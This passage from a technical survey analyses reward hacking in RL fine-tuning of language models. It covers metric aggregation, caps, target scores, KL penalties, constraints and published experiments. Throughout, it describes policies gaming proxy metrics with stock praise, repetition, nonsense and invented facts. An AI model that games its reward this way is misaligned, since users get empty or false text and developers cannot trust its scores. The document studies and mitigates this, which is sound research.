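| Sincere | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Gibberish | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The sincere review wins under all four rules. With the average as the reward and β = 0.02, gibberish falls from 98 per cent of outputs to less than one in a billion. Under a weighted sum, though, gibberish beats the sincere review again if sentiment carries more than 0.8 of the total weight. Even equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because the more variable metric dominates a plain sum. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for GRPO.

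### A stock sentence that wins under every rule

Now suppose that one output in a thousand from the reference model is the sentence "A wonderful film that everyone should see." It scores 0.99 for sentiment and 0.95 for fluency. Sincere reviews now make up 39.8 per cent of outputs instead of 39.9. Both classifiers are right, because the sentence is positive and fluent, but it gives the reader no information about the film.

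The stock sentence beats the sincere review by 0.97 to 0.85 on the average, 0.94 to 0.72 on the product and 0.95 to 0.80 on the minimum. It also wins under the priority rule, because it has the highest sentiment score of the texts that pass the fluency threshold. At β = 0.02, it makes up 50 per cent of the best policy's outputs under the average, 82 per cent under the minimum and 99 per cent under the product. The share is highest under the product because that rule happens to spread these scores furthest apart. A larger β would offset this, so the figures don't show that the product is the worst rule. At β = 0.01, the stock sentence makes up more than 99 per cent of outputs under all three.

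So the policy collapses to one stock sentence that scores very well on both metrics. A stricter aggregation rule can't prevent this, because there is no low score to penalise. Any rule that scores each text separately also can't detect the repetition, since the hundredth copy of a sentence gets the same score as the first. Only the KL penalty counteracts the collapse here, and it is too weak when β is small.

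### Capping each metric

Capping sentiment at 0.8 and fluency at 0.9, the sincere review's own scores, gives the stock sentence the same scores, so the two texts tie under every rule. The best policy therefore keeps them in their reference proportions of 398 to 1. At β = 0.02, it writes sincere reviews 99.75 per cent of the time and the stock sentence 0.25 per cent.

Capping the combined reward would be weaker than capping each metric separately. A text with a sentiment of 1.0 and a fluency of 0.7 averages 0.85, which would reach a combined cap of 0.85 even though its fluency is below target. With separate caps, its sentiment counts as only 0.8, so the text gets 0.75. A weighted sum of capped metrics reaches its maximum only when a text meets every target, so sentiment above its target can't make up for low fluency. Below the targets, one metric can still make up for another. With equal weights,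 a text that falls 0.2 short on sentiment earns the same as one that falls 0.2 short on fluency.

The caps remove the incentive to repeat the stock sentence, but they do not remove the repetition already present in the reference model. If that model wrote the stock sentence 5 per cent of the time and sincere reviews 34.9 per cent, the capped policy would write the stock sentence about 12.5 per cent of the time.

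Each additional cap also weakens the bound on harm. For a single metric, harm can grow by a factor of at most 1/P_ref(r ≥ c). With several metrics, the probability in that bound is the chance that a reference output meets all the caps. In the example this is still 0.399, because every text that passes on sentiment, apart from the gibberish, also passes on fluency. But if there were five metrics, and 40 per cent of reference outputs passed each one independently, only about 1 per cent would pass all five, and harm could grow almost a hundredfold. Adding metrics is therefore safest when the same ordinary good texts pass all of them.

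### When something valuable stays unmeasured

A third metric, for specific details about the film, would stop the stock sentence from scoring well. A fluent and positive review with invented details might then score well on all three. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a reward includes some but never all of the things people value.

Their model describes the world by L attributes. A person values all of them, but the machine's reward depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Increasing any of those J attributes always raises the reward. A shared resource limits how high all L attributes can be at once, and each attribute has a minimum value.

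The first theorem is that if optimisation settles at a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise a measured attribute. That would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

This might not be a bad outcome if the measured attributes gained enough. But by the second theorem, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level if an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough and if going far in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to ensure the latter condition, provided that the utility gained from a further unit of resource spent on an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

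For text, the shared resource could be length. Ziegler and colleagues' model had 24 tokens to continue a story, so the tokens it used for cheerfulness left fewer for the plot. Diminishing returns are also plausible, since the tenth compliment in a review adds less than the first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Optimisation eventually left people worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes the reward included.

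In a simplified version, no attribute can fall below zero, and the best possible total is 20, with each of the four attributes at 5. A reward that adds up two attributes pushes both to 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. With three attributes in the reward, the total is 17.3. If the system started at a total of 16, optimising two metrics would lower the total, while optimising three would raise it. Adding metrics can therefore help when the damage to the unmeasured attributes is limited. If it isn't, the second theorem applies even to a reward that leaves out only one attribute.

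A cap breaks the assumption that the reward always rises. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) says it is hard to think of a natural rule that violates this assumption. That is reasonable for objectives people want for their own sake, but less so for a cheap metric that only stands in for one. In the recommendation example, two measured attributes capped at 5 each use 50 of the 100 units between them. Taking more units from the other two attributes then earns no extra reward, so the proof of the first theorem no longer works.

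However, the caps have to be attainable together. Either attribute could reach 8 alone, but raising both to 8 would take 128 units. With caps at 8, the machine would again push both to 7.1 and the others to zero, as if there were no caps. A developer should therefore check whether known good texts reach all the targets at once, not only each one separately.

Even attainable caps only remove the reason to sacrifice unmeasured attributes, without protecting them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine could keep every unmeasured attribute constant, a higher reward would always mean higher utility, though they expect this to be hard to implement robustly. A KL penalty is a crude version of this idea, since it discourages changes of every kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose updating the reward regularly so that it always includes the attributes for which extra resources currently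 add the most utility. They prove that this helps locally, provided the machine doesn't waste resources or move too far between updates.

### When a metric can't be gamed at all

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask how good a proxy must be for maximising it to be completely safe. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy's average while lowering the true reward's average, and unhackable if no switch can do this.

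Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. Adding a second reward for the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

But this works only if the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. If it can choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, a policy that always cleans just the attic gets an average proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 90 per cent of the time, gets an average proxy reward of only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

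Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it is constant and so useless. For a model that writes one text per prompt, the argument compares any given policy with blends of the best and worst possible policies. One blend matches the policy's average metric, and one matches its average quality. If these blends have different proportions, a blend halfway between them beats the original policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the metric is hackable. For an unhackable metric, the proportions must therefore agree for every policy, including one that always writes the same text. The metric must then equal a × quality + b for every text, with a positive a, which makes it quality on another scale.

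An aggregation rule turns any number of metrics into one number per text, so the theorem covers every combination of metrics. It also covers capped rewards. Suppose the classifier and the readers both give a brilliant review 1.0, and the reward is capped at 0.8. A policy that writes 90 per cent brilliant reviews and 10 per cent lukewarm ones then averages a reward of 0.74, while one that writes only sincere reviews averages 0.80. Readers would rate the first policy higher, at 0.92 against 0.80.

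This example shows how strict the definition is, since the cap leads to good reviews either way. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better definition would count only cases in which a reasonable proxy leads to true reward below some threshold. The theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, so a reward could still work well for the policies that training reaches.

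The problem remains if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. A developer choosing among ten saved copies of a model has such a set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that their metric is such a proxy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the possible policies or the optimisation. They mention constrained reinforcement learning and quantilizers among the alternatives to maximising a reward.

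### The trade-off frontier

A common argument for constraints is that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises between metrics. A policy is on the trade-off frontier, or Pareto front, if no other policy improves the average of one metric without lowering that of another. The 2014 survey gives an example of three options that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. If the first objective has weight w and the second 1 − w, their weighted sums are 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. One of the first two sums is always at least 1.5, so no weights select the balanced option, but requiring both scores to be at least 1 does.

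But a policy that randomly picks each of the first two options half the time averages (1.5, 1.5), which beats the balanced option on both objectives. The balanced option was on the frontier only when the policy had to always choose the same option. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the averages stochastic policies can achieve form a convex shape with flat faces, so every policy on the frontier maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. Since a language model is a stochastic policy, the argument against weighted sums is weak where only averages matter.

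The KL penalty doesn't restore the advantage of constraints over fixed weights. With one constraint, some set of fixed weights would also have produced the best policy, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that the same is true with several. Searching for the weights during training can be unstable, because the policy and the multipliers may circle around the solution instead of settling. Li and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees apply to an average over the whole run, whereas developers deploy the final model.

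Finding the weights by hand can be difficult. Qiu and colleagues give the example of two options that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two has the same value, and with any other weights, the best choice is to use only one option. A KL penalty smooths this jump only slightly if β is small. If the reference model writes both equally often and β = 0.02, raising the first metric's weight from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the second option's share from 50 to 95 per cent. A developer who wants a 70/30 split would find it much easier to set a threshold on the average.

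Sometimes individual outcomes matter, not just the average. The survey notes that it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin, even if the average outcome is good. Similarly, if half the reviews are informative and the other half are pleasant, someone who reads only one doesn't benefit from the mix. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes between applying a rule to the average scores and averaging the rule's results. For the half-and-half mixture of (3, 0) and (0, 3), the minimum of the averages is 1.5, but the average of the minimums is 0.

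Training usually scores each output separately and maximises the average score. If the score is the minimum or the product of the metrics, the balanced text gets 1 and the two lopsided texts get 0, so the policy learns to write the balanced one. No weighted sum ranks the balanced text first, and constraints on the averages don't require it, because the half-and-half mixture of lopsided texts satisfies them. To get balance within each text, a developer has to apply the minimum, the product or the thresholds to every output.

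## Experiments with caps and target scores

A well-placed cap in theory resists gaming better than a KL penalty alone. To be worth using in practice, it also has to work better than a well-tuned KL penalty or well-timed early stopping, since both are already available to developers.

### What a KL penalty achieves on film reviews

Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, ran a real version of the three-review example. They gave the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 up to 64 tokens of a film review and had it write 48 more. The reward was a positivity score from a classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained with PPO. In some runs they adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near a chosen target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and in others they used no KL penalty. The figures are averages over five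 runs.

| Model | Sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| PPO, target KL 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| PPO, target KL 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| PPO, target KL 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| PPO, no penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

Without the penalty, sentiment rose three times as much as in the best penalised run. Perplexity rose by 30 per cent, and Distinct-2 fell by a third. Every output had 48 tokens, so length can't explain the fall in Distinct-2. The unpenalised policies wrote stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the prompt was about. One of them continued a thoughtful review of Ingmar Bergman's *Shame* with a string of recommendations and ratings. Each phrase is fluent, so this resembles the stock sentence of the previous section more than gibberish.

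Human raters saw a smaller loss of fluency than the automatic measures indicated. They rated coherence at an average of 3.60 for the untrained model, 3.46 for PPO with the penalty and 3.16 for PPO without it. The raters agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance, so these averages are rough. They also noticed the extra positivity, rating it 4.36 without the penalty and 3.58 with it.

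The table has no sentiment scores between 0.60 and 0.84. A looser penalty might have given a better compromise in that range, so these runs don't show the best a KL penalty can do.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also found two situations in which the penalty gave little protection. In one, the reference model was bad at the task. When the task was to write a sentence from a set of words or describe part of a table, the penalty pushed the policy towards nonsense, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Using a reference model that had already had supervised training reduced the problem.

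The other was a change in how the algorithm assigned credit for the final score to each token. Their default setting reduced a token's credit by 5 per cent for each later token, so the first of 48 tokens received about 9 per cent of the full amount. When every token received full credit, which they describe as the usual practice, perplexity rose from 33.5 to 41.0, almost as high as without a penalty, while sentiment rose only from 0.61 to 0.65.

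### What the penalty adds to early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, and that it widened the gap between the metric and quality. At the same distance from the starting model, penalised policies scored higher than unpenalised ones on the small reward model used for training, but no higher on the large reward model that stood in for human judges. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings, and they did not use the penalty in their other experiments.

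They also fitted a curve for quality as training proceeds:

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), the best place to stop. The constant a was nearly the same for small reward models of all sizes, but b varied with size, so the stopping distance has to be found again for each reward model. Policy size mattered much less, and a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

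One of their observations supports a cap on the score. They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When they plotted quality against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, so a cap on the score may carry over between methods better than a limit on KL divergence. It would not carry over perfectly, because PPO's quality peaked at a higher level. A cap chosen in a run without a penalty might also be too high for a run with one, since the penalty widens the gap between score and quality.

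More recent work has updated both baselines. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a new curve using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. They too describe a KL budget beyond which performance can level off or fall.

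Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for a replacement for the KL penalty. They point out that the penalty slows training and that some recent projects have dropped it for rule-based rewards. Their method maximises

E[r] − γ ‖∇E[r]‖²,

where ∇E[r] is the gradient, which measures how sharply the average score responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the charge. They argue that gamed outputs often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a small change in the text makes a large difference to the score. For example, a language model acting as judge may give a wrong answer high marks because of its formatting. In one of their runs, on school mathematics problems, the policy's true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew.

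They report that this method beat a KL penalty in several experiments. In one, a rule-based reward gave points for a correct answer and for the required format, and the method stopped the policy from focusing too much on the format. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, and it doesn't rule out gaming where many similar wrong answers get the same high reward. A cap also flattens the reward, but only above c, so any narrow peak below c remains.

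### A target taken from human reviews

Rita and colleagues tested the target reward −(r − r*)² on a similar film-review task with a larger model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The prompt was the first 10 tokens of a positive review, and the policy could write up to 160 more. The score r was a DistilBERT classifier's logit for "positive", the raw number from which the classifier calculates a probability. Unlike a probability, a logit has no upper limit. For each prompt, the target r* was the classifier's logit for the rest of the human-written review.

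They compared this reward with plain maximisation at several values of β and with supervised training on the human reviews. The target run had no KL penalty. They then asked a 70-billion-parameter chat model whether each output was positive about the film ("success") and whether a human had written it ("naturalness").

| Text | Average score | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
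| Llama 2 before training | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Supervised training | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Maximisation, β = 0 | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Maximisation, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Maximisation, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Target score | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Plain maximisation nearly destroyed naturalness, whereas the target run kept it at its original level and raised success from 0.73 to 0.93. This is better than the theory of caps suggests for a run without a KL penalty, since any text that scores r* satisfies the formulas, however strange. But training began from a fluent model, and once its reviews scored about as high as human ones, there was little incentive for it to change further.

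A tuned KL penalty (β = 0.1) did about as well as the target, with slightly higher success and naturalness. (The main text gives this naturalness score as 0.73, the appendix as 0.74.) Such small differences may not mean much. Without an example, the judge gave very low marks even to the human reviews, so the experimenters added a human review to its instructions. They consider its answers useful mainly for detecting extreme failures. The drop to 0.09 is such a failure, but the difference between 0.68 and 0.74 may just be noise.

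The target's main advantage is that it removes the need to search for β. Tripling β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the average score from 2.52 to 2.01, and Rita and colleagues stress that such effects can't be predicted before training. With the target, they still searched over other settings, such as the learning rate. But the target requires a human-written text for every training prompt. They suggest training a model to predict the score a human-written text would get for new prompts, but leave this to future work.

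The run at β = 0.1 also raises doubts about where to put the target. Its reviews scored well above the human average, yet the judge rated them just as natural. So quality did not start to fall at the human score, and the target may have stopped training earlier than necessary. The target also penalised outputs that scored above the human review. The experiment did not include a one-sided version, min(r, r*), which would have tested whether that penalty is useful.

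The target reward has a further side effect. For a given prompt, its average is

−E[(r − r*)²] = −(E[r] − r*)² − Var(r).

The variance term means the policy does better when all its outputs get the same score, even if their average is already right. This need not make the wording less varied, since many different reviews can have the same score. In the experiment, the spread of scores across prompts remained close to that of the human reviews. Rita and colleagues say their method encourages more diverse language, but they measured the scores and the judge's answers and did not compare the wording of different outputs.

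### Targets for perplexity and length

The same group also used a target for a measure of fluency. The reward was the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of Llama 2 gave to the text, which is the negative logarithm of perplexity. The policy continued Wikipedia articles from 64-token prompts. The results below are the group's averages converted to perplexities.

| Text | Log-probability per token | Perplexity | Naturalness |
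|---|---|---|---|
| Human articles | −1.95 | 7.0 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 before training | −2.28 | 9.8 | 0.20 |
| Maximisation | −0.19 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Target score | −1.94 | 7.0 | 0.33 |

Maximising the reward made the policy repeat itself. Asked to continue an article about the Alexander Briggs House, a historic house in Illinois, the policy wrote that the design "was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House" and then repeated the article's opening again and again. Holtzman and colleagues had described the same failure in text with very low perplexity. Setting the target at the perplexity of human text avoided the repetition.

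The target run matched the human score almost exactly but reached less than half the human naturalness. Its continuation about the house was readable but contained the claims that Briggs, a stonemason, was a member of the county's historic register and that the house had hosted fencing championships. Perplexity doesn't measure accuracy, so a perplexity target doesn't prevent such claims. Rita and colleagues got the same naturalness of 0.33 without this training, by making the original model slightly less likely to produce improbable tokens.

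Their third experiment used a learned model of human preferences as the reward for summarising Reddit posts. With a target for the preference score alone, the policy hit its target, averaging 4.17 against 4.14 for the human summaries. But its summaries averaged 138 tokens, more than three times the human average of 40. The untrained model's summaries were already 115 tokens long, so most of the excess was there before training, and a target on one score provided no incentive to shorten them.

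They then added a second target, the length of the human summary. The average length fell to 39.4 tokens, with a preference score of 4.23. For comparison, they trained a policy to maximise the preference score minus a fixed penalty per token. The best penalty they found in a search was 0.005 points per token, and this policy averaged 50.2 tokens and scored 4.68. For both policies, the judge's answers differed from its answers about the human summaries by the same total amount. As before, using a target avoided the need for a search but did not clearly produce better text.

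The summarisation task doesn't test resistance to gaming, because even plain maximisation without a penalty did not cause a collapse. It reached a preference score of 5.64, and the judge called 98 per cent of its summaries natural. Rita and colleagues think the quality of the preference model may explain why there was no collapse. The experiment does show that a length target can be precise, since the policy came within one token of the human average.

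### Four ways to limit a learned reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reward ceiling in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, using a learned reward model rather than a cheap metric. They first trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on good answers to a wide range of requests. They then used PPO with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005) to raise its score on a reward model that picked the preferred answer about 70 per cent of the time.

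The simplest limit they tried was a fixed ceiling, min(r, 5). In runs of two passes through the data, lowering the ceiling reduced the reward and raised the share of answers that a judge preferred to the starting model's. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. They report these results only as curves and leave the fixed ceiling out of their final comparison, so its rank against the other limits is unclear.

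Three of the other limits were:

- a moving clip, which forces r into the interval from μ − s to μ + s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores;
- min–max scaling, (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), with the lowest and highest scores so far;
- a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))), where r_ref is the score of an answer that the starting model gave to the same prompt.

They also tried standardising the score as (r − μ)/s. They used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each policy's answers against the starting model's on a public benchmark. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and 50 per cent means no improvement. The last column is for the saved copy of each policy that did best on a separate test set during training.

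| Reward | Win rate after one pass | Win rate of best saved copy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Standardised score | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Moving clip | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The methods produced very different results by the end of training. The policy trained on the unchanged score answered a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a passage about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". The final policy trained with the sigmoid beat the starting model in 71 per cent of comparisons.

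The best saved copies, by contrast, were almost equally good. Even the moving clip had produced a policy with a win rate of 71 per cent before it collapsed. Early stopping therefore did as well as any ceiling when there was a reliable judge and regular checks. The sigmoid made the timing far less important, which matters when human evaluation is too expensive to repeat throughout training. Fu and colleagues say their method gives more time in which to stop but doesn't improve the best result. They still expect gaming to appear if training goes on long enough.

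Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The sigmoid's final policy did better than the saved copy that was supposed to be its best, which suggests that the results vary by at least a point or two. The abstract gives the lead over competing methods as at least 5 percentage points, but the lead over min–max scaling was 3.8 points on the adjusted win rate and 4.4 on the unadjusted one. None of the benchmarks measured diversity, so this experiment also doesn't show whether a cap preserves it as the theory predicts.

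### Why a moving clip is no ceiling

The moving clip failed because its limits move with the policy's scores. Suppose the first thousand outputs have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the upper limit at 2. Outputs that score 2 still get more reward than outputs that score 1, so training pushes the average up. If the next thousand outputs average 2, with the same standard deviation, the running mean becomes 1.5 and the running standard deviation 1.12. The upper limit rises to 2.62, so training now rewards even higher scores. The clip reduces the effect of unusually high scores in each round, but it sets no fixed level above which higher scores stop increasing the reward.

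Ramamurthy and colleagues saw something similar with a limit on vocabulary. In their variant of PPO, the policy could choose only among the next tokens to which a recent copy of itself gave a higher probability. The copy was updated during training, so the restriction changed with the policy. Without a KL penalty, this variant reached a perplexity of 41.4, hardly better than the 41.9 of ordinary PPO.

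Min–max scaling has no fixed ceiling on the original score either, since a higher r always gives a higher reward. It probably worked better over one pass because it weakened the reward relative to the KL penalty. If the scores range over 10 points, scaling divides every difference between them by 10, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 10. Each new extreme score widens the range and weakens the reward further. But Fu and colleagues found that min–max scaling no longer worked over two passes, while the sigmoid still did.

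The sigmoid acts as a soft cap. Its slope is 0.25 when an answer scores the same as the starting model's, 0.10 when it scores 2 points more and 0.018 when it scores 4 points more. An answer 4 points ahead earns 0.98 out of a possible 1, so improving it further adds little reward. The raw score at which the reward flattens depends on the prompt, because r_ref does. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, but applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without any reference, gave much worse results.

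Fu and colleagues also tested a sigmoid shifted 3 points higher and made three times as steep. It started with almost no slope, but at 4 points above the reference its slope was 0.14, nearly eight times that of the ordinary sigmoid. The policy improved more slowly at first and gamed the reward later, which fits the prediction that a cap set too high gives little protection. In their runs, several of the failing methods began to game the reward at a score of about 6, so a fixed ceiling of 5 was just low enough to prevent this. A developer would need a held-out measure to find the score at which gaming begins, and the constraint experiments below use such measurements to set their thresholds.

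### Gaming or unstable training?

Fu and colleagues think that large rewards make it harder for PPO's second network to predict scores, and that the network's errors then cause overly aggressive changes in the policy. If they are right, a ceiling helps partly by keeping training stable, whether or not it also removes an incentive to game the score.

Their theoretical support for this is limited. One theorem bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ here is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose value. Their PPO runs used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. Their other theorem, on the choice of the sigmoid, compares it only with random rewards that have the sigmoid as their average, so it doesn't show that a sigmoid is better than a simple cap such as min(r, 5).

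The result for the standardised score also suggests that large rewards are not the whole explanation. Standardising normally keeps scores within a few points of zero, yet the win rate of the policy trained on the standardised score still fell to almost nothing.

The results with GRPO, which has no second network, support their account more strongly. With the same base model and data, GRPO showed no gaming, even with the unchanged score. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but the reward fell too, so this was not overoptimisation. The result doesn't mean that GRPO is immune to gaming, because it comes from a single setting and GRPO may have pushed the policy less hard than PPO did.

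The algorithm also determines which limits can have an effect. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so multiplying all scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the advantages. Min–max scaling and standardisation therefore made no difference in the GRPO runs. The sigmoid changes the relative distances between scores, and it performed slightly better than the unchanged score late in training.

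## Experiments with metrics as constraints

A constraint applies to the metric's average rather than to each output, so the trainer has to keep measuring that average and adjusting the metric's weight. This raises the practical problems of choosing a threshold and keeping the adjustments from destabilising the run.

### Training a multiplier

Suppose a developer wants film reviews with an average sentiment of at least 0.80 that otherwise stay as close as possible to the reference model. Each round of training then has four steps:

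1. The policy writes a batch of reviews, and the trainer averages their sentiment scores.
2. The trainer subtracts this average from 0.80. The result is the shortfall, which is negative if the average is above the threshold.
3. The trainer multiplies the shortfall by a step size and adds it to the multiplier λ, but never lets λ fall below zero.
4. The algorithm updates the policy with the reward λ r(x, y) − log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

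Here are four rounds with invented numbers, a step size of 10 and a starting multiplier of 5:

| Round | Average sentiment | Shortfall | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 7.7 |

In the first two rounds the average is below the threshold, so the multiplier rises. When the multiplier is 9, a review that scores 0.1 higher gets 0.9 more reward, enough to offset the penalty for making it about 2.5 times as probable as under the reference model. In round 3 the average passes the threshold and the multiplier starts to fall. But at 8.5 it is still higher than the 8.0 of round 1, so the average rises again in round 4. The multiplier depends only on the policy's past behaviour, and this lag can make the average swing above and below the threshold.

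If the average must equal 0.80 exactly, the multiplier can also become negative, in which case a higher score lowers the reward. If the average has an upper limit, the multiplier grows when the average exceeds that limit, and the trainer subtracts the weighted metric from the reward instead of adding it.

### Two cheap metrics for dialogue

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) constrained two metrics at once in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. Each prompt was a snippet of conversation, and the model had to write the next reply.

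The two metrics were METEOR and an intent score. METEOR measures how closely a reply matches the human reply in words, synonyms and phrasing. For the intent score, a classifier sorted replies into categories such as "inform", "question" and "direct", and a reply scored 1 if its category matched the human reply's and 0 otherwise. Most results are averages over five runs of 128,000 training steps each, with an update every 1,280 steps.

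They scored quality by averaging six other automatic metrics, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and did not collect human ratings. Three of the metrics measured word overlap with the human reply (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2). The other three were meant to measure diversity, including a count of unique three-word sequences and the length of the longest output.

This score is a weak substitute for human judgement. SacreBLEU is a standardised way of computing BLEU, so the score in effect counts BLEU twice. All three overlap metrics use the same human reply as METEOR, so half of the quality score measures something close to one of the rewards. None of the six metrics directly measures fluency. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that they wanted a score for which Goodhart's law held, meaning one that would eventually fall as either reward rose, rather than a model of human preferences. They therefore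 built overoptimisation into the experiment, and the results show only how well different methods dealt with it.

### Finding the proxy points

Policies were first trained to maximise METEOR alone or intent alone, without a KL penalty, to find where quality stopped improving. In both cases the quality score rose and then fell, and it followed the same pattern when plotted against the KL divergence.

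The peaks of these separate runs are poor thresholds for training on both metrics, because training on one metric also changes the other. In a METEOR-only run, the METEOR score at which quality peaks depends partly on the policy's intent score at that point. The researchers therefore plotted quality against both metrics together and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to the points, ignoring regions with little data. The surface was highest at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. These scores differed from the two separate peaks, and using them as thresholds gave better quality.

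Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the metrics. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing more and less strongly correlated pairs of metrics. They also note that the best pair is predicted from the fitted surface and that no individual run reached it.

An intent threshold of 0.48 means that only about half the replies should have the same intent as the human reply. More matches would be fine in themselves, but training further to get them would reduce overlap and diversity too much. A per-output cap could not enforce this limit. Each reply scores 0 or 1, so a cap at 0.48 would only lower the reward for a match from 1 to 0.48, and the policy would still maximise its reward by matching every time.

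### Four ways to use the thresholds

The group compared four ways of using the thresholds, written θ below, with ordinary PPO on a fixed weighted sum of the two metrics.

| Form | What training optimises | Condition on each metric's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised distance | −Σ α (r − θ)², with fixed weights α | none | worse than the two best |
| At least | closeness to the reference model | at or above θ | among the two best, but intent overshot |
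| At most | weighted sum of the metrics, with a limit on KL | at or below θ | stayed below θ, but unstable |
| Exactly equal | closeness to the reference model | equal to θ | slightly the best at the end |

Both the "at least" and the "exactly equal" forms of the constraint beat ordinary PPO, but not by a wide margin. In Moskovitz and colleagues' main comparison, the plotted quality scores for all five methods lie between about 0.58 and 0.70.

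The constrained methods needed ten preliminary runs to find the thresholds, so to make the comparison fair, ordinary PPO and the penalised distance also got ten runs each to find good weights. The paper does not describe a similar search over the KL target for ordinary PPO, and a better target might have narrowed the gap.

They suspect that adjusting the weights and the policy together helps. In theory, the right fixed weights would give the same policy, since a minimum on an average is equivalent to a KL penalty. So the advantage probably came from the path training took, or from thresholds being easier to choose well than weights. The second explanation is supported by three runs that were three times as long, in which the "exactly equal" form was more stable than ordinary PPO. Fixed weights that give good results after 128,000 steps keep pushing the metrics up after that, whereas the target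 set by a threshold stays the same.

The penalised distance has the same form as the target rewards that Rita and colleagues took from human texts. It works badly for a binary metric if the trainer applies it to each output. With a target of 0.48, a matching reply loses (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27 points and a mismatched one loses 0.48² = 0.23, so the policy loses slightly less if it never matches. This may have contributed to the weaker result.

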